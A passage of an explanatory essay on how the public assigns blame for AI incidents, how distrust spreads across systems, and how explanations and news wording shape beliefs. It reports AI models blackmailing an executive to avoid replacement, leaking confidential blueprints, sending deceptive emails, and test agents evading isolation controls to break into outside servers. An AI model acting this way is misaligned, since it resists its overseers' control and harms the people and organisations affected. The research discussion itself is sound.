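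Many surveys can't distinguish blame shifted from others to the AI from additional blame. If people must rank the culprits, as in Hou and colleagues' study, the AI can move up only if another party moves down. Petersen and Almor had students rate each party separately, which allows for additional blame, but they had too few students to draw a firm conclusion.

Lima and colleagues also used separate ratings, and they had 1,153 participants in three experiments. In the first, a company's AI turns down a job applicant called Taylor. In the other two, a hospital's AI classifies Taylor as a non-critical patient, and after eight hours of waiting Taylor either sees a doctor or dies. Participants rated how much the AI, its developer and the organisation using it were to blame, from 0 to 6, and explained their rating of the AI in their own words. Lima and colleagues sorted the explanations into four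 kinds, some of which overlapped, and estimated how much more or less blame went with each kind:

| Explanation of the AI's rating | Blame for the AI | Blame for the developer | Blame for the organisation using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine made the decision or is to blame | +1.77 | +0.33 | −0.04* |
| People programmed it, or it only followed its programming | −1.02 | +0.51 | +0.13* |
| Nobody can blame software | −1.36 | −0.29* | +0.02* |
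| Somebody should have overseen it | +0.10* | −0.36 | +0.45 |

*Not statistically significant.

Participants who pointed to the machine blamed its developer slightly more, so the developer's figure in the first row is positive and does not suggest that people moved blame from the developer to the AI. By these estimates, a participant who mentioned only the machine's role would blame the AI about 2.8 points more than one who mentioned only its programming, while the two would differ by only 0.2 points in how much they blame the developer.

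Participants chose their own explanations, so these figures show that some opinions occur together but not that one causes another. The categories also match the three views only loosely. Someone who writes that people developed the AI may be stating a fact that is consistent with all three views, and someone who writes that the AI made the judgment doesn't necessarily think it wanted anything.

In their third experiment, Lima and colleagues tried to change people's picture of the AI by telling some participants that the system had learned which patients to prioritise without explicit rules from its developer, a description close to the habit view. This had at most a tiny effect on how far participants thought the developer had programmed or controlled the decision, and no clear effect on blame. They suggest that such beliefs may be hard to change, though a brief statement in a story is a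 weak way to try to change them.

The content of the AI's decision mattered more. When the system justified its decision by Taylor's sex or race, participants blamed the developer more (partial eta squared was 0.17 in the first experiment and 0.06 to 0.07 in the others). They hardly changed their rating of the AI, which fits Bigman and colleagues' suggestion that people are reluctant to see machines as bigots. Giving an innocuous reason instead of none did not clearly change how much they blamed the AI or anyone else. The patient's death mainly increased blame for the hospital.

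*Exploring Responsibility Attribution in Realistic Scenarios Involving Intelligent Agents* offers some evidence on the other side. In its experiment's scenario, an adviser on a healthcare platform gives incorrect medical advice and a user loses money. Describing an AI adviser in human-like terms had no significant effect by itself. But participants who credited the AI with deeper human-like qualities blamed the platform less, as the shield argument predicts. They also trusted the AI adviser more, so they may simply have thought well of such services. The analysis was exploratory, and the experiment did not randomly assign these beliefs.

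A company may avoid more blame by presenting its AI as software without motives than by presenting it as a colleague. Bigman and colleagues randomly divided 211 people into two groups, one of which compared two firms that had discriminated against women. That group judged the firm that used an algorithm slightly less harshly than the firm that used a human specialist (54 against 60 on a 100-point scale of blame, punishment and anger). In another of their experiments, participants were less likely to find a company legally liable if an algorithm had discriminated.

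Even this advantage isn't reliable. In another experiment, 458 people were more outraged at the company that used an algorithm than at the other company before they read about any discrimination (24 against 11 on a 100-point scale). Bigman and colleagues had expected this, because people often dislike leaving such decisions to algorithms. After participants read about the discrimination, their outrage at the two companies no longer differed significantly (64.5 for the one with the algorithm and 60.2 for the other).

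The claim that people blame companies less when they see an AI system as having agency rests mainly on one exploratory correlation so far, and the larger set of correlations from Lima and colleagues suggests the opposite.

### Whom the British public held responsible

In August 2026, after news that AI agents had broken into outside organisations' systems during testing, YouGov asked the British public who is most responsible for such incidents. Most (56%) named the company that built and deployed the system. Another 14% named individual researchers or engineers, 8% the government or regulators, and 7% the company whose systems the AI had entered, while 14% didn't know.

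The answers YouGov reports don't include "the AI itself". Their shares add up to 99%, so if YouGov did offer that answer, at most a few per cent of respondents chose it. If it didn't, we can't tell from the poll how many people would have blamed the AI. Respondents also had to name whoever was most responsible, so someone who blamed the company most and the AI almost as much would be counted only in the 56% who named the company.

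The poll is still evidence against the strongest fears about companies being shielded from blame. After weeks of headlines about AI "going rogue", most people named a company, and few blamed the organisation that had suffered the break-in. But the answer they chose combines building a system with deploying it. Lima and colleagues' participants distinguished between the two, and in many incidents different firms build and deploy the system.

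### From one system to all of them

Blame concerns the incident, while distrust can spread to systems that had no part in it. Manoli and colleagues tested this with a story about an office assistant, which was either a human or an AI. In the immoral version, the assistant deliberately downloads malicious software so that the damage will excuse its delays, and its colleagues get into trouble. In the neutral version, it downloads ordinary software and everyone carries on working.

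Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely the assistant and others of its kind would be to do various immoral things. The first experiment, with 720 people, asked about chatbot assistants or human assistants in general. The second, with 684 people, named the assistant Ezal and asked about all AIs and all humans. The values of *d* are approximate, calculated from the published averages and standard errors.

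| Group that participants rated | After the neutral story | After the immoral story | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 | 0.9 |
| Human assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 | 0.7 |
| All AIs | 2.51 | 3.61 | 0.8 |
| All humans | 4.05 | 4.15 | 0.1 |

A story about one AI behaving immorally made people think worse of AI as a whole, while a story about one human doing so barely changed their opinion of humanity. Manoli and colleagues call this difference in how far opinion moved a double standard. The AI story also made people less inclined to think that AIs deserve good treatment (from 4.28 to 3.65). Even after that story, people thought AIs less likely than humans to behave immorally.

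People also readily generalise about other people if the group is narrow enough, as the results for human assistants show. Manoli and colleagues changed several things between the experiments, including the name, the size of the group and whether participants rated both groups, so it isn't clear which change stopped participants generalising from one human to others. They suspect that people see humans as varied and AIs as similar, and they point out that people have little experience of AI. Someone who has known hundreds of people learns almost nothing about humanity from one saboteur, but may learn a good deal about AI from the first case they read about.

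Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, found a similar asymmetry in public services, including benefits and law enforcement. In 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants, people generalised the failures of government algorithms more broadly than those of human officials. Longoni and colleagues attribute this to the belief that algorithms resemble each other more than people do, not to a general dislike of algorithms.

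### When one failure says something about the next system

Longoni and colleagues describe their participants as overgeneralising. They found that people generalise more from algorithms than from officials, but that doesn't by itself mean people are wrong to do so. Two officials may read the same rule differently, whereas two offices that run the same software can make an identical mistake on an identical file. In that case, people would be right to treat software failures as more alike than officials' mistakes.

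How far distrust should spread depends on what caused the failure and on which other systems share that cause. A rough estimate of the chance that a second system has the same fault is

chance = s + (1 − s) × b

Here *s* is the probability that the fault comes from something both systems share, and *b* is the probability that the second system would have the same fault from a separate cause. Suppose the retailer's agent that deleted customer records runs on the same model as another shop's agent, and *b* is 10%. If the false report about the deletion probably came from the model's training (*s* = 80%), the chance that the other agent has the same fault is 82%. If it probably came from the retailer's own instructions (*s* = 10%), the chance is 19%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a reader who doesn't know the cause can't tell how much to distrust other systems.

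Products from different companies may run on the same model under different names, and customers often can't tell. In that case, distrusting all of them is more reasonable than distrusting only the one in the news. Different models may also share a weakness because developers train them in similar ways. In Anthropic's 2025 tests, for example, models from every developer tested leaked blueprints in at least some runs.

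The same tests also show the limits of such generalising. Without an assigned goal, Claude Opus 4 usually resorted to blackmail, while GPT-4.1 almost never did. Even products that share a model can behave differently, because the instructions and software around it also affect behaviour, as they did for OpenAI's research model. Readers go well beyond the evidence if they conclude from one incident that all AI systems will attack their users, or if they assume that a fault must be confined to the product that made the headlines.

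People can also generalise wrongly from how a system performs on one task to how it will perform on another. The economics blog Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) quotes a study in which people assumed that whatever is hard for humans is hard for AI. They therefore read too much into an AI's failures at tasks people find easy and its successes at tasks people find difficult. For example, a chatbot may miscount the letters in a word and still write sound code, or write sound code and still delete the wrong records.

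### What each view would lead people to demand

Each view implies a different answer about which other systems to distrust, and so how broad the remedy should be. On the instruction view, correcting the order or the permissions is enough, and there is little reason to avoid another firm's product. On the habit view, distrust should extend to products that share the same model or training. Regulators would want to know which products share the model, have them all tested and hold back those that fail, much as they might recall every car with the same faulty brake. On the desire view, any system capable enough to have its own aims is suspect, which favours a ban on building more capable ones.

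None of these experiments sorted people by view and then asked which remedy they preferred. Lima and colleagues recorded explanations and blame, but not what participants wanted done. Pauketat and colleagues came closer with their invented assistant Corion. Describing it as autonomous never changed support for banning advanced AI, which counts somewhat against the idea that the desire view leads straight to bans, although Corion's aims were harmless. Bigman and colleagues asked the Norwegian technology workers whether the company should apologise, carry out an internal audit or get rid of the algorithm or person that had discriminated. The answers didn't differ significantly between the algorithm and human cases, but with 155 people the study would have detected only a fairly large difference.

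Manoli and colleagues measured how prone participants were to see human traits in things and whether they thought AI could ever be sentient. Distrust still spread after the researchers controlled for these differences. This doesn't show whether people who hold the desire view generalise their distrust more than others do, which would require comparing the two groups.

Among the remedies YouGov's respondents chose from, legal liability for companies had the most support (64%), followed by stricter regulation of testing (61%), independent audits before deployment (42%) and self-regulation by the industry (24%). Audits before deployment suit the habit view best, because auditors look for tendencies that nobody wrote down. Liability fits all three views, since a company can be liable for a bad order, for careless training or for failing to confine something it believed to be dangerous. Its popularity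 is therefore weak evidence of what people think drove the agents.

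## Which explanations of how AI works change what people believe

If a wrong picture of AI leads readers to misjudge an incident, a better explanation might help. Researchers have tried short videos, one-sentence definitions, metaphors, online lessons and a game in which people play the part of a language model. Most had some effect, but researchers tend to describe very different effects as "understanding".

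An explanation can make people feel informed. It can also teach them the mechanism, for example that a model composes its answers instead of fetching them from a database. It can lower mind attribution, so that people credit the system with fewer thoughts, feelings or intentions, and it can help them predict what the system will do. One of these effects can occur without the others. People may feel informed but be wrong about how the system works, or know every stage of training and still think that the model has a will of its own. Someone who firmly denies that a chatbot wants anything may still be astonished when an agent leaks a document without being asked to.

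### Machines, tools and companions

For *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) made three videos about language models, each under five minutes long and based on one of Dennett's stances. In the machine video (the physical stance), a narrator explains that a model gives every word in its vocabulary a probability and then picks one of the most likely. For example, it might continue "My favorite summer activity is going to the..." with "beach" or "mountains". In the tool video (the design stance), the narrator lists uses such as summarising text and gives tips on writing prompts. In the companion video (the intentional stance), the narrator compares talking to a model with talking to a close friend "who truly cares about you".

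The three videos share a narrator, an introduction and a passage on how models learn from huge amounts of text. But the companion video shows the model as a robot, while the other two show it as a box.

In November 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 470 US adults with little knowledge of AI to watch one of the videos or none. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they thought language models had each of 40 mental capacities. The researchers sorted these capacities into three groups using a statistical analysis of the ratings.

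| Average rating | Companion video | The other three groups |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 capacities | 2.76 | 2.40 |
| Cognitive (such as reasoning and remembering) | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional (including intentions, beliefs and free will) | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video raised the overall rating by about a third of a point, which is a Cohen's *d* of roughly 0.4 if we estimate the spread of answers from the published confidence intervals. The effect remained when Chen and colleagues left out the five capacities the video mentioned, so viewers inferred more than the narrator had told them.

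The emotional group includes intentions, beliefs and free will, so that row is the closest to the desire view. Even after hearing that a model is like a caring friend, viewers on average rated these capacities near the bottom of the scale. The video made people somewhat less sceptical, but most clearly remained sceptical.

The machine and tool videos did not change mind attribution. The published averages imply a rating of about 2.38 for these two groups combined and 2.44 for people who saw no video. Given the spread of answers, the two videos are unlikely to have lowered the rating by more than about a quarter of a point. Ratings of emotional capacities had little room to fall, but ratings of cognitive capacities could have fallen much further, so explaining next-word prediction apparently doesn't stop people from believing that a model reasons or remembers.

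That doesn't necessarily mean the explanation failed, because a lower rating is not always more accurate. The cognitive group includes "doing computations", which language models certainly do, and "remembering things", which they do in some senses.

The videos made people feel better informed. People who had watched any of the three were more confident in their ratings than people who had watched none (4.95 against 4.47), although the average ratings were about the same. Viewers of the machine video were also more confident that they could get a model to do what they wanted (5.15 against 4.70 without a video), even though that video contains no advice on using a model. Asking readers whether an explanation helped may therefore measure little more than their confidence.

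### Catching a model that contradicts itself

In August 2025, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants, who rated ten of the capacities. The companion video again raised mind attribution. This shows that the effect can be repeated, but not whether the original participants were still affected nine months later.

Meanwhile, people came to rate the cognitive capacities of language models slightly lower (5.22, down from 5.58). Their average rating of the models as having intentions, beliefs, thoughts, free will and self-awareness hardly changed (2.19, up from 2.14).

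This time, participants also answered eight factual questions with the help of replies from an invented model called Theta. Each question had two possible answers, and the researchers chose ones that few people could answer from memory, such as whether one can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal. Half of Theta's replies contradicted themselves. One contained the claim that diving there is possible, followed by the claim that diving is completely banned in the area. The researchers recorded how often participants' answers matched Theta's.

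| | Theta's reply was consistent | Theta's reply contradicted itself |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | 85% | 62% |
| Those who had seen the machine video | 87% | 57% |

Viewers of the machine video reacted more strongly to contradictions than other participants did (*p* = 0.004). Overall reliance was between 74% and 77% in all four groups, although Chen and colleagues had expected the videos to change it. The machine video therefore made people more selective but not more suspicious of Theta in general.

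This effect is useful but narrow. Half of the contradictory replies still gave the right answer, so distrusting them would not by itself have improved anyone's score. Spotting a contradiction in a text is also much easier than foreseeing what an agent will do with access to a database.

Working with Theta also seems to have changed some beliefs. Among people who had seen the companion video, those who rated cognitive capacities before the questions gave 5.83, and those who rated them afterwards gave 5.41. The drop was similar among people who had seen the tool video, from 5.33 to 4.79. Seeing a model contradict itself may lower people's opinion of its intellect more than a lecture on word prediction does, but this analysis was exploratory, and the difference across all participants was not significant. Ratings of emotional capacities, including intentions, did not change.

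### Five definitions of AI

A single sentence is easier to fit into a news story than a video. In its pilot survey of 250 people, the FrameWorks Institute first collected participants' own definitions of AI, then had them rate nine statements, such as "AI can develop a consciousness" and "AI is only as good as the data it is given". Each person next read one of five definitions, chosen at random, and rated the same statements again. In shortened form, the definitions were:

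1. AI is a computer process for identifying patterns in large amounts of data.
2. AI is a computer process for making connections in large amounts of data.
3. AI can process large amounts of data and identify patterns within it.
4. AI can do this, but cannot make meaning or predictions like humans can.
5. AI can do this, but does not have awareness or consciousness like humans do.

Only 21% of participants said their understanding of AI had changed, yet average answers to the nine statements improved. Either a minority accounted for the improvement or some people changed their answers without noticing. The first and fifth definitions worked best. People who read them were more likely to describe AI as detecting patterns and less likely to focus on sentience.

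The pilot had no comparison group that skipped the reading, so some of the improvement could come from answering the same questions twice. Some statements also nearly repeat the definitions. A person who has just read that AI identifies patterns in data can agree that it "is designed to search for patterns in data" without understanding much. According to the fifth definition, AI is not conscious, and people who gave less weight to consciousness after reading it may simply have accepted that claim.

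According to the institute's main 2026 brief, readers of the fifth definition were also the most likely to say their understanding had changed. In focus groups and interviews, people who had argued that AI thinks for itself and might one day take over seemed reassured when they read that it has no consciousness. They began to discuss AI as a technology that humans can control. The institute counts this as a success, because it wants people to stop worrying about what it calls unrealised dystopian dangers and to consider how institutions use AI today.

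But the conclusion these participants drew doesn't follow from what they had read, because whether a system is conscious and whether people can control it are separate questions. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got around the controls meant to isolate them, and people could establish this without settling whether the agents felt anything. Someone who reasons that AI isn't conscious and therefore does only what people want has replaced the desire view with the instruction view, and will be just as badly prepared for such an incident.

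The institute warns of another side effect: people may come to see AI as objective because it lacks human failings. It therefore recommends adding information about biased data and human involvement. People did not learn from a definition alone that AI can be biased.

The FrameWorks Institute's August 2026 toolkit, *Communicating the Social Implications of AI*, recommends a longer definition, in which AI also uses the patterns it finds "to make predictions or support decisions". None of the five definitions in the pilot included this, so the pilot results may not apply to the longer definition. The addition suits a program that scores hospital patients by risk, but is less suited to an agent that deletes files or sends emails, because such an agent also acts on its predictions.

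### Echoes, amplifiers and shredded data

The institute then tested longer messages. In December 2022, it tried seven metaphors in 50 short interviews, comparing AI to an amplifier, steroids, a telescope, the plot of a film, a credit score, a rigged game and a saw that cuts grooves. After the pilot, it surveyed 1,557, 2,931 and 3,379 US adults in three waves. Some participants read a message for at least 30 seconds before answering questions, while others went straight to the questions. The messages included a metaphor in which AI tears data into shreds and tapes them back together, but the institute recommended the echo and amplifier metaphors.

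The table gives the published changes compared with people who read no message.

| Message | Belief | Change |
|---|---|---|
| People choose the data, design the system and interpret its results | AI doesn't need humans | −4.4% |
| The same, with a passage on human bias | AI doesn't need humans | −6.2% |
| AI echoes society's biases | Biased generative AI causes harm | +1.8%* |
| AI echoes the interests of the powerful | Biased generative AI causes harm | +6.5% |
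| AI amplifies society's biases | AI is unbiased | −4.0% |
| AI amplifies society's biases | Biased AI causes harm | +3.6%† |

*Not statistically significant. †Significant only by a weaker standard, as is apparently one of the two changes in the first two rows.

These effects are small, as might be expected from a message that takes half a minute to read. Almost all of them concern bias. The messages reflect the programme's initial focus on algorithms in policing, child welfare and health care, the subject of an earlier brief by the FrameWorks Institute (2021). The surveys also asked whether AI can feel emotions or develop a consciousness, but the published graphs don't cover those answers. The evidence that a definition reduces talk of sentience therefore comes from the pilot and from conversations with small groups, not from the thousands of people in the three waves.

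The surveys are also old. The institute says they ran between July 2022 and March 2023, but also says that focus groups held in August 2023 helped shape them. Either way, most participants had probably never used an AI agent, and many had little or no experience with chatbots.

The echo metaphor fairly describes how a model picks up a stereotype from its training text, but it could mislead people about behaviour that resembles nothing in the training examples, such as the wish to harm humans that some models expressed after training on insecure code. None of the institute's metaphors covers reward, which is the other half of the habit view.

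### Playing the part of a model in training

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes LLMimic, a game meant to teach people about reward by having them play the role of a language model. The player first predicts the next word from a list of options, then imitates example answers to questions, and finally compares two acceptable replies and must pick the one that a reward model scores higher. A running score goes up or down after each choice, and short notes explain ideas such as hallucination.

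In December 2025, the researchers randomly assigned people to play the game or watch an 11-minute video on the history of AI, and analysed the results for 274 of them. Afterwards, players rated their own AI literacy at 55.2 out of 70 across ten questions, compared with 51.4 for viewers. The difference is a Cohen's *d* of about 0.6, but the questions measure only how well people think they understand AI. Trust in AI fell by about the same amount in both groups, perhaps because both the game and the video discuss the limits of AI.

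Participants then dealt with an AI agent that asked them to donate to charity, tried to get money out of them for no stated purpose, or recommended a hotel. The odds that the agent succeeded were 42% lower among players than in the video group. Because this figure compares odds, the drop in successes is smaller. If the agent had persuaded half of the video group, it would have persuaded about 37% of the players. The result is only just significant (*p* = 0.045), so the true effect could be much smaller.

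The game contains examples of manipulation, and in the second stage players write persuasive messages. Players may have resisted the agent because they recognised its tactics, which someone could teach without mentioning training. Fan and colleagues would need to test a version of the game without this material to find out whether that was the reason.

They also did not report whether players attributed more or less mind to AI afterwards, and the effect could go either way. Players see the score and choose replies that will raise it, but a model in real training doesn't have to know or care about its score. Players could therefore come away believing that language models want high scores. Højmark and colleagues found signs of something similar in versions of o3, but training a model with reward doesn't necessarily have this result.

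### Lessons that lower or raise mind attribution

Telling people directly about a product's human-like features seems to work better than describing its mechanism, at least for making it appear less human. In *The impact of persuasion literacy training on anthropomorphization, privacy, and self-determined interactions*, Markus, Baumann and Pfister (2025) tested two online modules that teach students what makes voice assistants such as Alexa seem human, how this helps the assistants influence users, and what users can do about it. Afterwards, students understood the persuasion better and saw the assistants as less human-like.

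This is the clearest reduction among these trials, but the modules explicitly discussed human-like features, and students may have given the answers they thought were expected. Seeing Alexa as less human-like is also different from changing one's mind about whether an agent has goals.

Learning with a chatbot can have the opposite effect. Han studied 23 beginners on a course that used ChatGPT to teach programming and text mining. By the end, they attributed more human-like psychological qualities to ChatGPT and trusted it more, but they also worried more about privacy. The course had no comparison group, so it is hard to say what caused the change, though students who get weeks of patient help from a chatbot have some reason to think of it as a tutor. The result is still a reason not to assume that every course involving AI makes people see less mind in it.

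Showing people that chance affects a model's answers had no clear effect either way. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) had 19 people at their university each read a single answer from GPT-4, a set of ten answers to the same question, and another set of ten with similar passages highlighted. The researchers expected the sets of ten to remind people that they were dealing with a machine that samples from many possible replies. In one puzzle, GPT-4 had to work out which of three women has an elder brother, and several of its ten answers wrongly named Keira, whom the puzzle describes as the oldest child in her family.

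Neither trust nor the impression of human-likeness changed significantly. The study was too small to rule out an effect, since only about five people worked on each question. The interviews suggest another reason for doubt, because people drew different lessons from the same display. Some took agreement among the answers as a sign that the model was reliable, while one participant thought varied answers showed how much it knew.

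People who see repeated runs of a model can draw the wrong inferences from them. A model with a strong bias will repeat the same error ten times, and a model with no information about a subject can still produce varied answers. They therefore also need to know what a high or low rate does and doesn't show.

### Experts who know the mechanism

If knowing how a model works made people see less mind in it, AI practitioners should be much more sceptical than the public. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) surveyed both groups on whether AI models are or will become capable of thought and consciousness, and whether they will need legal protections similar to human rights. Most people in each group rejected both ideas, though some agreed. About half of all respondents rejected them strongly.

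The two groups differ in many ways besides technical knowledge, so the survey can't isolate the effect of that knowledge. But the survey fits the result of Chen and colleagues' machine video. Members of the public who know little about word prediction are already sceptical about machine consciousness, and some specialists who understand word prediction well don't reject the possibility that machines could be conscious.

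Someone who learns that a model predicts words learns how it produces text, but whether they think it could also have beliefs depends on what they think a belief is. Two engineers may agree on every step of the computation and still disagree about whether the model has a mind, just as Patel and Seth disagreed while relying on the same published reports about the Hugging Face attack.

### What has improved, and for how long

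The trials differ so much that ranking them would be misleading, but it is possible to set out which effect each explanation had.

| Explanation | Feeling informed | Knowing the mechanism | Attributing less mind | Predicting behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine video | More confidence | Not tested | No clear change | Not tested, but viewers relied less on contradictory replies |
| Companion video | More confidence, with all videos combined | Not tested | The reverse, since attribution rose | Not tested |
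| First and fifth definitions | 21% reported a change across all five definitions | Better answers, without a comparison group | Less focus on sentience, without a comparison group | Not tested |
| Message on human involvement | Not reported | Fewer people thought AI doesn't need humans | Not reported | Not tested |
| LLMimic | Higher self-rated literacy | Mostly self-rated | Not reported | Not tested, but players resisted persuasion better |
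| Modules on voice assistants | Greater awareness of persuasion | Better understanding of persuasion | Lower | Not tested |
| Ten answers at once | Not reported | Not tested | No significant change | Not tested |

Chen and colleagues, the FrameWorks Institute's surveys, and Fan and colleagues all measured the effects of an explanation in the same session in which people received it. Chen and colleagues point out that people encounter many messages about AI, some of them contradictory, and that nobody knows which will prevail. For example, someone who watches the machine video may see an advertisement for an AI companion the next day.

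*In AI We Trust?* (Horowitz) describes a study in which 200 undergraduates at Worcester State University read an explanation of AI in either technical or human-like language. They answered questions about anxiety, trust, human-like qualities and knowledge before reading, immediately afterwards and two weeks later. The abstract gives predictions but no results. Two weeks is a short follow-up, but it would be enough to distinguish a lasting change from the immediate effect of the wording.

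### Nobody has tested prediction

The last column of the table matters most for incidents, but it contains only two indirect results. Freire and colleagues argue that AI literacy should help people match both their enthusiasm and their concerns to evidence of what a system can reliably do. Attributing less mind to a system doesn't guarantee this, because a person who does so may predict its behaviour less accurately.

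Suppose, for example, that three readers know Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 96% of runs of Anthropic's test when it faced both replacement and a conflict with its assigned goal. They then forecast how often it used blackmail when it faced replacement but had no assigned goal, and when it faced neither replacement nor a goal conflict. The forecasts below are invented, but the observed rates are real.

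| Reader's belief | Replacement only | Neither | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| It blackmails people only to carry out its assigned goal | 0% | 0% | 43 points |
| It blackmails people whenever it can | 96% | 96% | 53 points |
| It wants to avoid being replaced | 96% | 0% | 5 points |
| *Observed rate* | *86%* | *0%* | |

The third reader holds a version of the desire view and predicts far better than the first, who attributes no wants to the model. But the third reader would not have expected Claude Opus 4 to leak confidential blueprints in the companion test, where the model wasn't threatened with replacement. Someone who had learned only that the model isn't conscious would have no basis for either prediction.

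In a proper experiment, researchers could randomly assign people to read about next-word prediction, reward, human involvement, or nothing. Participants would then read the set-up of a staged test and estimate how often the system misbehaved in each version, including the control runs. Two weeks later, the researchers could ask again about a different system, to check whether people had learned a way of reasoning or just remembered figures. Anthropic has already published the rates for its 2025 tests, so researchers could check the estimates without running new tests.

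## How to report an incident so that readers can judge it

Most people who hear about an AI incident read a few paragraphs about it and never watch a video on how models work, so what they can conclude depends on which facts the reporter included. Yet much of the advice journalists get about AI is about which verbs to use.

On 23 September 2026, the Associated Press (AP), a US news agency whose Stylebook is a standard reference for journalists, asked writers not to give AI systems human characteristics. It posted that "Artificial intelligence systems do not think, feel, want or understand" (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown*). AP advises journalists to explain instead what a system does and how well, who built it and whom it might affect (quoted in Columbia Journalism Review, *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'*).

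When AP first added guidance on covering AI to its Stylebook in August 2023, it already advised against giving AI systems human characteristics or gendered pronouns. According to Meir, in *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook*, AP also wanted coverage to show such things as where a system is in use, whether anyone regulates it and who makes money from it. AP warned reporters not to quote a company on the power of its technology without checking the claim. In May 2026 it added an entry on the term "AI agent". According to Roush (2026), in *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry*, writers who use the term should explain what the technology does in the case at hand.

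Several people who work for AI companies objected to the September post. Alan Rozenshtein of Anthropic doubted that a style book should make such confident statements about metaphysics, and Henry Shevlin, now at Google DeepMind, pointed out that people routinely use mental language without meaning it literally. Dean Ball of OpenAI replied that AI systems clearly think and understand, because they can solve famous mathematical problems on their own. Ball's argument covers only two of AP's four verbs, since solving a mathematical problem is not evidence that a system feels or wants anything. Rozenshtein's objection is stronger, because philosophers disagree about whether AI systems have desires, and AP could have given the same practical advice without taking a side.

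Accuracy is a better reason to follow AP's advice than any expected effect on readers, because a reporter who writes that an agent "panicked" has stated something nobody checked. Supporters of the advice expect it to change how readers react. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) warns that human-like terms can shift perceived agency away from developers and institutions, and Davis, in *AI needs a new vocabulary*, argues that they can exaggerate threats. The experiments on wording found little or no such effect on average. Verbs are only part of the problem. *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism*, which draws on more than 50 articles from major publications, also warns against repeating companies' press statements uncritically and playing down the limitations of AI tools.

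### The child and the hotel Wi-Fi

In an October 2026 column for the *Columbia Journalism Review*, Anika Collier Navaroli answers a reader who asked what journalists should do instead of humanising AI. Navaroli describes a young relative who connected an iPad to a hotel's Wi-Fi, having learned on an earlier holiday that the password required only a surname and a room number. Navaroli attributes the child's success to pattern recognition and "a ton of motivation". Nobody would say the child had "gone rogue", and Navaroli sees the recent AI incidents in much the same way.

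The comparison makes "going rogue" look silly, but it relies on what the child wanted. Readers have to know that the child wanted to play *Roblox*, and not only about the pattern recognition, to predict what will happen at the next hotel. The comparison also leaves out that OpenAI's agents had to get around controls meant to keep them off the internet, whereas hotels want their guests to use the Wi-Fi.

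Navaroli calls the attack "OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face". This wording fits the advice in *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization* (Bender and Inie, 2026), which recommends describing systems by what people build or use them for, and treating the people as the ones who act. It shows that OpenAI had a role, and the company did run its test with reduced safeguards. But making a company the actor can also add a claim, just as "panicked" does. Someone who reads only that OpenAI hacked Hugging Face may well conclude that OpenAI ordered the attack. A report can name the company without implying this by saying that agents OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's servers, although nobody had told them to. Bender and Inie concede that their alternatives can be longer and a little clunky, but the extra length seems justified here.

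### What a reader loses with the verbs

Words about purpose often help readers predict what a system will do next. In Anthropic's blackmail test, some models used the executive's affair in other ways. *Agentic misalignment* describes one run in which Claude Sonnet 3.6 emailed the executive's wife, posing as an automated security alert, and another in which Gemini 2.5 Flash told all the company's employees. A reporter who avoids every word about purpose has to present these and the blackmail as three unrelated kinds of email. "The models were trying to stop the shutdown" connects them and leads readers to expect a fourth method if somebody blocks the first three.

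There is also evidence of this purpose. Before Claude Sonnet 3.6 emailed the executive's wife, it wrote that the email would make him deal with a personal crisis instead of the shutdown.

A sensible rule would be to say what a model was trying to do if further runs could show that claim to be wrong. If the models blackmailed the executive to stop their replacement, they should not blackmail him when no replacement is planned, and in the control runs none did. Saying the models were "terrified of being switched off" adds no prediction that these runs could test.

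Reporters can often replace a mental verb with the evidence for it. Fortune wrote that Claude Opus 4 threatened engineers who "it believed" were planning to shut it down. Writing "after it read emails about its replacement" instead would have added few words and shown readers where the supposed belief came from.

Answering AP's four questions doesn't reliably supply the facts that people left out when they retold these stories. A reporter could answer all four about the blackmail test: the system reads and sends email, it does so competently, Anthropic built it, and it could affect anyone whose secrets it can read. Readers still wouldn't know what instructions the model had, how often it resorted to blackmail, or what it did when nobody planned to replace it. The questions suit a tool in regular use better than a single event. AP's guidance also suggests technical questions, and good ones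 could fill some of these gaps.

AP's older warning about company statements may matter more for incidents than its advice on verbs, because the company that ran a test often writes the only record of it. In the blackmail study, Anthropic partly automated the counting by having another of its models, Claude Sonnet 3.7, classify the transcripts, with some help from simple text searches. Anthropic also published its code, so a reporter could ask an outside researcher to repeat some runs and read the results. Navaroli's main practical suggestion, to consult experts, would be most useful here.

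### Why this happened and not something else

People who ask why something happened usually have an alternative in mind. If a friend asks why you took the train, the useful answer depends on whether they expected you to drive or to stay at home. Philosophers call this kind of answer a contrastive explanation. Peter Lipton argued in 1990 that it has to identify a cause of what happened that has no counterpart in the case where it didn't happen.

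Many true statements about an AI system don't explain an incident. A language model predicts the next word whether or not it blackmails anyone, so word prediction can't explain why it blackmailed someone in one set of runs and not in another.

The question "Why did Claude Opus 4 blackmail the executive?" is therefore several questions. The last row of the table is about the companion test, in which the model could leak confidential blueprints.

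| Why did Claude Opus 4... | What differed | What the answer points to |
|---|---|---|
| blackmail him when it faced replacement (86%) but not when it would stay (0%)? | The emails about its future | An aim that replacement would frustrate |
| blackmail him instead of pleading with managers, which it prefers to do when it can? | The researchers had closed off other options | The people who designed the test |
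| blackmail him without an assigned goal (86%) when GPT-4.1 did not (about 0%)? | The model | How each developer trained its model |
| leak blueprints in 84% of runs with one assigned goal and in 2% with another? | The goal in the instructions | Whoever wrote the instructions |

Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 eight different goals in the companion test, none of which called for a leak. The model leaked most often when the goal was individual autonomy and least often when the goal was to put ethical principles first, so the instructions clearly mattered.

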